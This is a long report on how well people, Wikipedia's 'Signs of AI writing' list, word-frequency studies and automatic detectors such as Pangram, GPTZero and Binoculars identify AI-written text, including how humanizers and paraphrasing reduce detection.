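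Participants who received feedback improved their odds of a correct answer by about 5% with each additional pair, which would multiply the odds by more than two and a half over the whole session. Participants did not improve without feedback.

The feedback seems to have worked mainly by weakening participants' mistaken tendency to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. They found the machine's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when they found the human passage more readable as when they found the machine's more readable. With feedback, the ratio was about three and a half. Several participants who received no feedback were consistently wrong, as if they could tell the passages apart but had the labels reversed. The researchers saw no such pattern among people who received feedback.

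Milička and colleagues also asked participants how often they used LLMs, and frequency of use did not predict accuracy. This appears to contradict Russell and colleagues, but the question covered any kind of use, and most participants were students or recent graduates. People who use a chatbot to look up facts or fix a spreadsheet have little reason to study its prose, whereas Russell's experts mostly edited and proofread for a living. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites a little evidence that experience helps. In one test, the editorial board of a medical journal did poorly overall, but members who had used LLMs before did better.

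### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the reading conditions. Participants in the profile experiments judged short texts within seconds. Russell's experts read ten times as many words over several minutes and could take breaks. Loth and colleagues found that volunteers became less accurate after about 30 news items, which they attribute to fatigue. The profiles also came from base models, which probably had fewer stylistic habits to notice.

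But these differences cannot explain why Russell's four non-experts were right only about as often as the readers of profiles. The non-experts read the same GPT-4o articles as the experts, with the same instructions.

Knowing a subject well evidently doesn't make readers good at detecting AI text. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists judging abstracts in their own field were right 49.3% of the time, and a similar study of ear, nose and throat specialists found 44.7%. Ramos lists a study of 63 German university lecturers, who recognized 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. These people had read thousands of papers in their fields, but probably few that they knew an LLM had written. By contrast, Russell's experts worked with machine prose regularly, Wang's annotators did research on it, and Sadallah's reader had a summary of how it differs from human prose.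 The type of text also matters, since even Wang's annotators were only guessing when they judged tweets.

The other important difference is how the studies selected readers. Jakesch and colleagues averaged over everybody who signed up, while Russell and colleagues kept only readers who passed a test. Both results can be true of the same population. If one reader in five were right 90% of the time and the rest 52%, the average would be just under 60%, close to the 59% that Kalashnikova and colleagues measured. But the average could also be 59% if every reader had a slight ability and nobody had a strong one. Individual scores from that experiment could distinguish these possibilities, because each participant judged about 37 texts. A reader who is right 90% of the time would typically get 33 of them right, and one who is right 59% of the time would almost never get that many.

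## Wikipedia's list of the signs of AI writing

Wikipedia's volunteers keep a long list called *Signs of AI writing* because people paste chatbot text into the encyclopedia without saying so. WikiProject AI Cleanup, the group behind the list, has tracked such text since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. The details below come from the list's June 2026 version.

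The editors listed patterns that recurred in suspect articles, drafts and comments, and illustrated them with passages from Wikipedia. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces an earlier introduction to the list, in which the editors mention "many thousands of instances" of AI-generated text.

Editors compiled the list from text they already believed was machine-written, so it omits any sign they never noticed. If they sometimes mistook a person's prose for a chatbot's, that person's habits may be on the list too. Some of the examples are certainly machine-written, though, because whoever pasted the text left in the chatbot's remarks to its user.

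### What is on the list

The table follows the guide's main groups of signs. The examples are inventions about an imaginary footbridge.

| Group | Typical signs | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Claims of importance, travel-brochure praise, unnamed experts, a closing remark about challenges | "The footbridge stands as a testament to the town's resilience. Despite its popularity, it faces several challenges." |
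| Language and grammar | Overused words, "serves as" for "is", "not just X but Y", groups of three, an "-ing" phrase at the end | "It serves as not just a crossing but a meeting place, highlighting the town's warmth, energy and pride." |
| Formatting | Heavy bold type, capitalized headings, lists with bold labels, many em dashes | "**Daily Use:** Commuters love it — and so do cyclists." |
| Text meant for the chatbot's user | Offers of help, blanks to fill in, remarks about missing information | "Here is a neutral draft about the footbridge. Shall I add a section on its history?" |
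| Markup | Formatting code that Wikipedia does not use, links with a tag naming ChatGPT | Hash signs in front of the heading "Early Years" |
| Citations | Works that do not exist or do not support the claim | A real engineering handbook, cited without a page number for the day the footbridge opened |
| Comments to other editors | Assurances of good faith, complaints about accusations | "I am fully committed to neutrality and would welcome guidance on any specific concerns." |

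Other signs appear only when an editor looks at a person's whole record. Someone whose comments are full of mistakes may suddenly write flawless paragraphs, or someone writing about an Indian university may use American spelling.

The editors also list signs that don't work, including perfect grammar, "robotic" prose, formal vocabulary and a lack of sources. The non-experts who judged magazine articles in the previous section relied on several of these. The editors say chatbots overuse particular words, but formal vocabulary in general is not evidence of AI writing.

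### What editors may do about a sign

The guide is advice that the Wikipedia community has not adopted as policy. The editors warn that LLMs learned to write from people, including Wikipedia's own contributors, so a person may have written a text that shows the signs. They also ask colleagues not to simply remove the signs. Excessive bold type is easy to remove, but it may point to invented sources or unsupported claims, which are harder to find once the bold type is gone.

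Even the most technical signs can leave doubt about whether AI wrote the text. A link whose tracking tag names ChatGPT is nearly conclusive evidence that someone used ChatGPT, but that person may have used it only to find the source and written the sentence themselves.

Wikipedia's binding rules on using LLMs are stricter than its rules on proving that someone used one. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia began to allow speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion, for LLM-generated pages that nobody has reviewed. Only the most objective signs on the list are enough on their own to justify speedy deletion. In March 2026 the community banned using LLMs to write or rewrite articles, though editors may still use them to copyedit their own writing or translate articles from another language's Wikipedia.

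Much therefore depends on editors' judgment, which the guide overestimates in one place. Citing the experiment with frequent chatbot users, its editors reason that an expert who is right 90% of the time and tags ten pages has probably made one false accusation. That is true only if about half the pages the expert reads are machine-written. If only one page in ten is, half the accusations are false. Editors who read only pages that already look suspicious should do better. The guide also warns that false accusations can drive newcomers away.

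### Words: the rise of "delve"

Abstracts of scientific papers are a good place to test the guide's vocabulary, because millions of them exist from before and after ChatGPT. Studies of the COVID pandemic estimated excess deaths by comparing the observed number with the number expected from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to estimate the excess use of words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts.

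For each word, they found the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, and extended the trend to get an expected share for 2024. In 2024 "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 14 times as many and "showcasing" in 11 times as many. For common words, the difference between the actual and expected shares is more informative than their ratio. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

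A word can suddenly become more common for reasons other than AI. "Zika" reached 40 times its expected frequency in 2017, and "coronavirus" and "lockdown" rose enormously a few years later, because researchers had started to study the things these words name. But of the 454 words with unusual increases in 2024, 379 were style words, mostly verbs, and no new disease explains why biologists would start using a verb like "underscore" more often.

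The same research group refined the method in 2026. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used nearly 1.2 million full papers and trends from 2018 to 2022. Their calculation for the word "these" shows how it works. On the earlier trend, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained "these", and 50% did. Suppose that LLMs helped with a share β of the abstracts, and that a share p of those contain the word. Then

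0.50 = (1 − β) × 0.33 + β × p, so β = 0.17 ÷ (p − 0.33).

Nobody knows p, but it can't be more than 1, so β is at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25%. The bound is loose because LLMs leave "these" out of many abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues tightened it by counting abstracts with at least one word from a larger set, chosen to give the highest reliable bound. By this method, LLMs helped write at least 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers the December figure was 89%, which includes papers where an LLM polished a few paragraphs.

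These estimates assume that people's own word use would have followed the old trend. They are too high if scientists have picked up the words from chatbots and now use them in their own writing, and too low if scientists deliberately avoid the words. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated papers and recovered the right answer, but the simulation treated the human word frequencies as known, so it doesn't address this problem. A mid-2025 survey gives the estimates some support, since more than 70% of respondents reported using LLMs for help with writing.

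A word's frequency can be strong evidence of how many abstracts in a million had LLM help, even when the word is weak evidence about any single abstract. If 68% of abstracts had LLM help, the equation implies that 58% of those contained "these", compared with 33% of the others. Finding the word in an abstract therefore multiplies the odds of LLM help by only about 1.8. "Delves" was much stronger evidence. If LLMs helped with 31% of abstracts in 2024, "delves" must have been nearly 90 times as common in those as in the rest. But few abstracts contained it, so its absence was almost no evidence that an abstract was written without LLM help.

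A reader who reacts to any one word on a long list will suspect many papers written without AI. Before ChatGPT was in wide use, 83% of the full papers already contained at least one of 251 marker words. Many good markers are also too ordinary to notice. Kobak and colleagues needed only ten common words, including "within", "across" and "particularly", to get a lower bound of about 13% for 2024. Wikipedia's editors collected words that had caught their attention, such as "tapestry", and they cite studies of word frequency, so agreement between their list and those studies is not independent confirmation.

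Repeated phrases are another sign. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large body of machine text and 870 times in the human text, and people used a wider range of both words and phrases. Wikipedia's editors also complain in the guide that chatbots avoid repeating words, for example by calling a painter's friends "non-conformist artists" in one line and "like-minded artists" in another. Both can be true, because a model may avoid repeating a noun within a paragraph and still use the same stock phrases in every article.

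### Grammar

The "-ing" phrase at the end of a sentence is one of the best-supported items on the list. In a study of 66 linguistic features by Reinhart and colleagues, GPT-4o and at least one other model overused it. Post-trained models also used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. *LLM style*, a page of notes by Reinhart, adds that GPT-4o and Llama 3 leaned towards dense, academic prose even when the prompt came from fiction or a television script.

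Chatbots also seem to avoid "is" and "are". The guide cites a study showing that the use of these words in academic writing fell by more than 10% in 2023, after years with little change. The two words also became rarer when the researchers had GPT-3.5 revise sentences from 10,000 abstracts.

These signs are less useful when an LLM modifies a person's text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that LLM-modified scientific writing has more negations and adverbial clauses and fewer conjunctions. But given a random pair of texts, one modified and one not, a statistical model using such features would pick the modified one only about 65% of the time.

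Personal essays change more. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with LLMs contained half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits, LLMs increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas human revisions typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. The readers of online profiles who took first-person pronouns as a sign of human writing were using a cue that didn't work for those base models but would probably work better on today's essays.

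Wikipedia's rules let editors use an LLM to copyedit their own text, so an editor who follows the rules may still produce prose with the same signs as a banned article.

### Plots

The guide's editors leave out signs that are specific to fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs in plots, which a writer can't change by swapping words. It starts with 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a collection of pirated e-books. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred a writing prompt from each story, and five models then wrote a story for every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. This produced 51,336 machine-written stories. Stories in the whole set averaged about 4,750 words.

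Other LLMs did most of the analysis because 60,000 stories were too many to read by hand. One compared 600 stories and proposed multiple-choice questions, such as how often the story jumps in time. Another answered 304 of these questions for every story. The researchers checked 240 answers against human judgments and found good agreement. They trained a classifier on the answers, excluding 47 questions that touched on style. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that penalizes both missing machine stories and labeling human stories as machine-written.

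The table gives the share of stories with some of the features that separated the two groups.

| Feature | Machine stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The story names emotions directly | 8% | 29% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
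| The narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% |

No single feature is decisive. A narrator who explains the theme multiplies the odds of a machine author by only 1.5, because half of the narrators written by humans do it too. Thirty of the best features together scored 84.8.

The models also differed from one another. Events in Claude's stories escalated least. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources, and Gemini wrote the tidiest endings and the bleakest settings. The classifier, using plot alone, identified the correct source out of six (five models and the human authors) about 68% of the time, against 17% for guessing. It mostly confused DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi with one another. These descriptions of individual models may be unreliable, because an earlier abstract of the same study, quoted in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is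 Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, gave dream sequences as GPT's distinguishing habit.

The comparison also somewhat favors the human stories. They had passed through editors, and many came from popular anthologies with writers such as Stephen King and Joyce Carol Oates. Each model had one attempt at a premise that another program had inferred. An amateur's first draft might also explain its theme and skip the subplots, so the 93.2 may not hold for a writing class or a self-publishing site. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) also notes that features of this kind indicate some aspects of narration but do not fully capture concepts such as point of view.

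### Why the models write this way

The main suspected cause is post-training on raters' preferences. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers it along with other possible causes, including the training algorithm and the settings that control how the program chooses each word. Most of the comparisons of base and post-trained models earlier in this report favor post-training as the explanation.

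Juzek and Ward found that the post-trained Llama used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of those were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts. Post-training had therefore moved the model's vocabulary away from human usage. But some of the largest increases are based on very few uses. "Nuanced" rose more than eightyfold, from about once in 2.3 million words in the base model's text. The list of the largest increases also includes "radar" and "theanine", which raters probably didn't favor. The post-trained Llama had also received training other than learning from preferences, so the comparison can't show that raters' choices caused the changes.

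"Signs of AI writing" favors a different explanation, which is that an LLM tends towards whatever is likely to fit the widest range of cases. Unusual facts are statistically rare, so the model replaces them with common praise. In the guide's example, the inventor of the first train-coupling device becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry".

The plots of the machine stories fit this idea. When Russell and colleagues represented each story by the answers to the questions about it, the five models were close together. The average human story was 1.6 times as far from the models' averages as those averages were from one another. For 58% of the prompts, the human story was the most unusual of the six, compared with 17% expected by chance. But models from different companies could also resemble each other because of similar training data or post-training, and the study included no base models,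 which might have separated these causes.

A preference for likely words also can't explain all of the vocabulary. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a study by Reinhart in which GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Merely preferring likely words would be unlikely to produce this, so something else must have, probably post-training. An article in Scientific American suggests that a model may also prime itself with words it has already used, which could amplify a preference but would not explain where it came from.

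The two explanations may apply to different signs. A tendency towards safe choices would explain the vague praise and tidy plots that models share, while post-training would explain the verbal habits that differ between companies and change with each release.

### Tells that faded and tells that lasted

The words typical of AI writing have changed over time. The guide sorts its "AI vocabulary" by period, with 19 entries for 2023 to mid-2024, when GPT-4 was typical, and 12 for the GPT-4o period that followed. Only four remain from mid-2025, with GPT-5: "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing". "Delve" became less frequent during 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. The latest list may be short partly because editors have had less time to add to it.

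Three of the four remaining words are "-ing" forms that chatbots attach to the ends of sentences, so the construction seems to have lasted longer than most of the vocabulary. The broader vocabulary also persists in published text. Holzwarth and colleagues found that almost all the words on a 2024 list of marker words were still more common in 2025 abstracts than in 2022 abstracts.

Other tells were easier for companies to remove. OpenAI tried to suppress em dashes in GPT-5.1, and Russell and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 uses them much less. The editors have moved several signs to a historical list, including "it's important to note", a closing paragraph that begins "In conclusion", and answers that stop mid-sentence. Praise has become subtler, with fewer claims that something is the best.

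New signs have replaced some of the old ones. Since 2025, chatbots have tended to list the newspapers that covered a subject as proof that it is notable, or to say that a shopping mall has a strong presence on Instagram. Chatbots that can search the web attribute their own shallow analysis to a named critic who may have written nothing like it. In 2026 the editors recorded two people posting nearly identical requests for an assessment of sources.

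Russell and colleagues expect plot features to last longer, since changing them means restructuring the story. In one test, Gemini rewrote clichés and overblown passages in 278 of its own stories, and the plot classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. This is good evidence that light editing won't hide the plot features, but much weaker evidence about future models, because a company that can train a model to use fewer em dashes might also train it to write subplots.

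Style still helps identify AI writing. On the same five models, a classifier that used only word statistics scored 99.7, better than the one based on plot. It was trained on tens of thousands of stories by those same models, an advantage no human reader has. A person who memorized the 2023 word list would be looking for words that the models have largely stopped using.

### Is it guesswork?

The critic Adam Kirsch argued in 2026 that looking for signs of AI writing is guesswork. The data support him when a reader relies on a single word or em dash. The word "these" and an explained theme each raise the odds that a text is AI-written by less than a factor of two, and many authors used words from Wikipedia's list before any chatbot did.

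Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Ten independent signs that each multiply the odds of AI authorship by 1.5 would together multiply them by almost 58. Real signs are not independent, though. A person who writes like a press release may produce most of the guide's content signs in one paragraph, and a reader who treats each as separate evidence will become far too confident. For vocabulary, the guide sensibly treats one or two of the listed words as possible coincidence and many of them as one of the strongest signs.

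Classifiers do well with weak signs because they learn from thousands of examples how much weight to give each one. The expert readers in the previous section seem to have learned something similar from experience, so Kirsch's charge is too sweeping, though it may still be right about an editor who has a list but no practice.

"Signs of AI writing" rules out AI use for any text older than ChatGPT's public release, though it says some of that text looks convincingly machine-written. If editors judged articles from before the release without seeing the dates, Wikipedia would learn how often its list misleads people.

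## Pangram and other automatic detectors

Most detectors are either statistical detectors or trained classifiers. A statistical detector calculates how predictable a text is to a language model, and it needs no examples of machine writing. A trained classifier learns from many texts whose authorship is known. Pangram, from a company in Brooklyn, is a trained classifier. GPTZero, another commercial detector, began as a statistical one.

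### Measuring how predictable a text is

Anyone who can run an LLM can pass a finished text through it and see what probability it assigned to each word. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

(1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64. The text's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, which means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 2.8 equally likely words. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.1 have a product of 1/1,600 and a perplexity of about 6.3.

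A program that mostly picks likely words tends to produce text with low perplexity, while people pick unlikely words more often. The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. The original GPTZero also measured "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies within a text.

Perplexity also depends on the prompt, which a detector cannot see. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the "capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Those two words rarely occur together, so the answer had higher perplexity than the average human text.

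Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by having two closely related LLMs process the same text. It first calculates how surprising the actual words are to one of the models (the log perplexity). It then calculates how surprising each next word would be, on average, to one model if the other had chosen it (the cross-perplexity), which is high when the subject is odd and many continuations are possible. The score is the first number divided by the second, and Binoculars flags texts that score below about 0.90 as AI-written.

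The second example above has an average surprise of 2.66 bits. If a machine's choices in the same places would average 3.2 bits, the score is 0.83 and Binoculars flags the text as machine-written. If they would average 2.2 bits, the score is 1.21 and Binoculars classifies the text as human. The capybara passage scored 0.73.

In 2024 the detector Binoculars identified more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a false positive rate of 0.01%. But it gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, on the machine side of its threshold, because LLMs' training data contains so many copies that they can predict its wording. Three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell on that side. They point out that the score measures whether a language model could plausibly have produced a text, as one could with the Constitution.

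The early results have not held up well. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) compared 16 detectors on 5,000 texts from ten collections, mostly older ones. They ranked the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Binoculars scored 0.616. Fast-DetectGPT, another statistical detector, scored 0.861. Its developers had originally reported 0.989, and three other teams had since measured 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46. Creo and Ranganath's own detector came first with 0.927, but they had trained it on texts from the same ten collections.

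### Learning from pairs of texts

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) explain how their company trained its detector. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and had LLMs write a "mirror" of some of them, matched in topic and length. The mirror of a four-star review of a business, for example, is another four-star review of that business, about as long. Without this pairing, the classifier might learn only that machine texts are longer or about different subjects. They also removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay" so that the classifier could not rely on them.

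Training on more random pairs stopped helping after about 40,000 examples per genre, because most of them were too easy for the classifier to learn from. So Emi and Spero ran the partly trained classifier on millions of other human texts and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They made a mirror for each, added both texts to the training set, trained again and repeated the process. This method, called hard negative mining, cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human texts kept out of training.

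A trained classifier depends on its examples. OpenAI trained one on its own models' output and withdrew it in 2023 because it was inaccurate.

### Watermarking

Watermarking can give much firmer evidence, but it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the program that generates the text picks tokens from a secret "green" set more often than it otherwise would. Anyone who knows the set can count the green tokens. If half of all tokens are green, a person will use about 100 of them in a 200-token text, and would reach 140 by chance less than once in 100 million texts. Readers would not notice the watermark. But as Emi and Spero point out, many models without watermarks are already public, and paraphrasing a text with a second model can remove the mark.

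### The failures of 2023

Detectors got their bad reputation in 2023, when researchers at Stanford University tested several on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. According to Hans and colleagues, commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of the essays as AI-written. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that the same study found detectors "near-perfect" on essays by American eighth graders. A likely explanation is that people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which gives their text low perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict it easily. OpenAI later cited possible harm to such writers as one reason for not releasing a detection tool.

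GPTZero updated its detector that October, but by Emi and Spero's count it still flagged 7.7% of the 91 essays, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" doesn't count as a flag. Pangram flagged none. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and about five (0.09%) of 5,600 essays by university students in Asia. Its training data included 165,000 texts by learners. Binoculars is a statistical detector, but it was 99.67% accurate on learners' essays both before and after their grammar was corrected.

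The severe bias found in 2023 therefore seems to have been a fault of particular detectors, which better ones can avoid. But Emi and Spero were testing their own product, and the largest independent tests since then have not reported separate results for non-native writers.

### The Chicago audit

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago, who declare no financial interest, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output. The human texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, and blogs, résumés and reviews. For each human text, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a passage of similar length on the same topic.

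A detector returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas first chose the threshold for each detector and genre that gave the largest gap between true and false positive rates. The table shows the range of errors across genres and models.

| Length of passage | Pangram: human texts flagged | Pangram: machine texts missed | Originality.ai: flagged | Originality.ai: missed | GPTZero: flagged | GPTZero: missed |
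|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (novels and résumés) | 0% | 0% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.6% | 0–0.5% | 0–3.2% |
| Medium (news and blogs) | 0–0.1% | 0–1.0% | 0–0.3% | 0–2.1% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Short (reviews) | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2.0% | 1.7–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7.0% |
| Under 50 words | 0–2.5% | 0–22% | not comparable | not comparable | 0–3.3% | 0–44% |

Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short to judge. The worst figures in the last row come from news, which apparently had only nine passages per model, so Pangram's 22% means two misses. The open-source classifier wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human texts, depending on the genre.

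These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds after seeing the answers. With a threshold of 0.5 on every text, which a user could set in advance, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% and missed 0.3% to 2.9%. Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, but it missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

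A score of 0.5 also means different things on different detectors, so Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. The institution then sets each detector's threshold to meet that cap on texts known to be human-written, and compares how many machine-written texts each detector misses.

With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed 0.1% to 0.35% of machine texts, Originality.ai missed 0.8% to 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, and the 0.7% of human passages it wrongly flagged scored close to 1. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging those passages was therefore too high to catch any machine text. With a 1% cap, GPTZero missed at most 2.9%. Pangram was the only one of the four detectors to meet the 0.5% cap with little loss of detection.

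Jabarian and Imas also tried capping the false positive rate at 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to test that cap, because a single false flag gives a rate of 0.05%. If one text in ten were machine-written, about 4% of the texts Pangram flagged would still be human-written, based on its results at the 0.5% cap.

### Tests on current models

Researchers have since tested the detectors on newer models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Epoch AI, a research group, tested detectors on 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and on texts on matching topics by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted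 Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite abstracts from the journal *PNAS*. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Pangram, combined 24 public datasets. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram on old web pages to check their estimates of how much of the web is machine-written.

| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
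|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of texts in languages other than English |

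Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a true positive rate of 99.66% for Pangram 4, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. The independent counts of false positives are consistent with the company's false positive rate. Originality.ai falsely flagged 19 texts, and 16 of them were fiction, about a tenth of the human fiction in the test. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which compared seven detectors, also ranked Pangram first and found that Originality.ai tended to call human texts AI.

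Almost all these human texts are from before ChatGPT. If people have since picked up chatbots' vocabulary, false positives could be more common on new writing than on old. Desai and colleagues found a hint of this when they used Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, as a detector. It flagged one of the 9,687 older texts (0.01%) and four of 812 recent news articles that Pangram called human (0.5%). A model may have written some of those articles, so the true false positive rate on recent writing is unknown.

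The misses that Nakajima and Mizuno found are harder to dismiss. Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports a similar failure with GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. Pangram 3.2 labeled 66% of that model's abstracts fully human, though version 3.3.2 did much better. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human.

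To study why this happens, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own classifiers, setting each to flag 1% of human abstracts. A classifier trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% in 18 of 20 cases. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%, the two models whose vocabularies differed most from those of their predecessors. Wikipedia's editors had the same problem when the words on their lists went out of date.

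Adding more training data didn't fully solve the problem. Running all 23 classifiers on each abstract caught nearly all the AI rewrites, but 11.9% of human abstracts triggered at least one of them. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

On these abstracts, a flag from Pangram is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose one abstract in ten is a Muse-Glimmer rewrite. A flag multiplies the odds by about 1,000, so a flagged abstract is almost certainly a rewrite. Even if the true false positive rate were 0.11%, the top of Nakajima and Mizuno's margin of error, the odds that a flagged abstract is a rewrite would be about 20 to 1. But an abstract that Pangram passes still has an 8% chance of being a rewrite, only slightly below the original 10%.

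In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened submissions to its position paper track with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Pangram's false positive rate on old journal abstracts is 0.02%. If that rate also holds for new position papers, the expected number of false accusations among the roughly 970 submissions would be about 0.2.

### Chatbots as detectors

Chatbots used to be poor detectors, but Desai and colleagues found that the best ones now match Pangram. They gave each model one text and asked who had written it. On their smaller sample, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. These models can also give reasons for a verdict, which Pangram does not do.

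Pangram was the cheapest commercial detector in the Chicago audit, but The Decoder reports that its API price has since risen to five cents per 100 words. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $376 with Pangram and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

But their reasons can mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before LLMs existed. On texts in which a model had written up a person's ideas, it was 35.4% accurate when it made this argument and about 80% accurate otherwise.

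### Text that a person and a machine both wrote

Human writing that an LLM has polished is harder to classify, partly because people disagree about how to label it. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through an LLM as AI prose, even when the model had changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram counts a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues left it out of that comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 81% of the polished texts.

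An institution also has to decide how to treat a "mixed" verdict. Counting it as AI use considerably raised Pangram's and GPTZero's false positive rates on the old essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*.

This matters especially for people writing in a second language, who have good reason to use an LLM for corrections or translation. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 says that AI translations and lists of references are outside the detector's scope. If a scientist writes a paper in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it, the detector's verdict may therefore be weak evidence of who did the thinking. Pangram acknowledges that its errors can lead to false accusations and serious harm.

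### Humanizers and imitation

Jabarian and Imas ran all their machine passages through StealthGPT, a humanizer that rewrites machine text to look human-written. GPTZero had missed at most 7% of the original passages in any genre, but it missed 26% to 77% of the rewritten ones. Originality.ai missed 2% to 21% of them, and Pangram missed at most 5%. Pangram's developer says that Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 humanizers.

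Plain paraphrasing had already defeated earlier detectors. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues reported that paraphrasing cut the true positive rate of DetectGPT, a statistical detector, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false positive rate of 1%.

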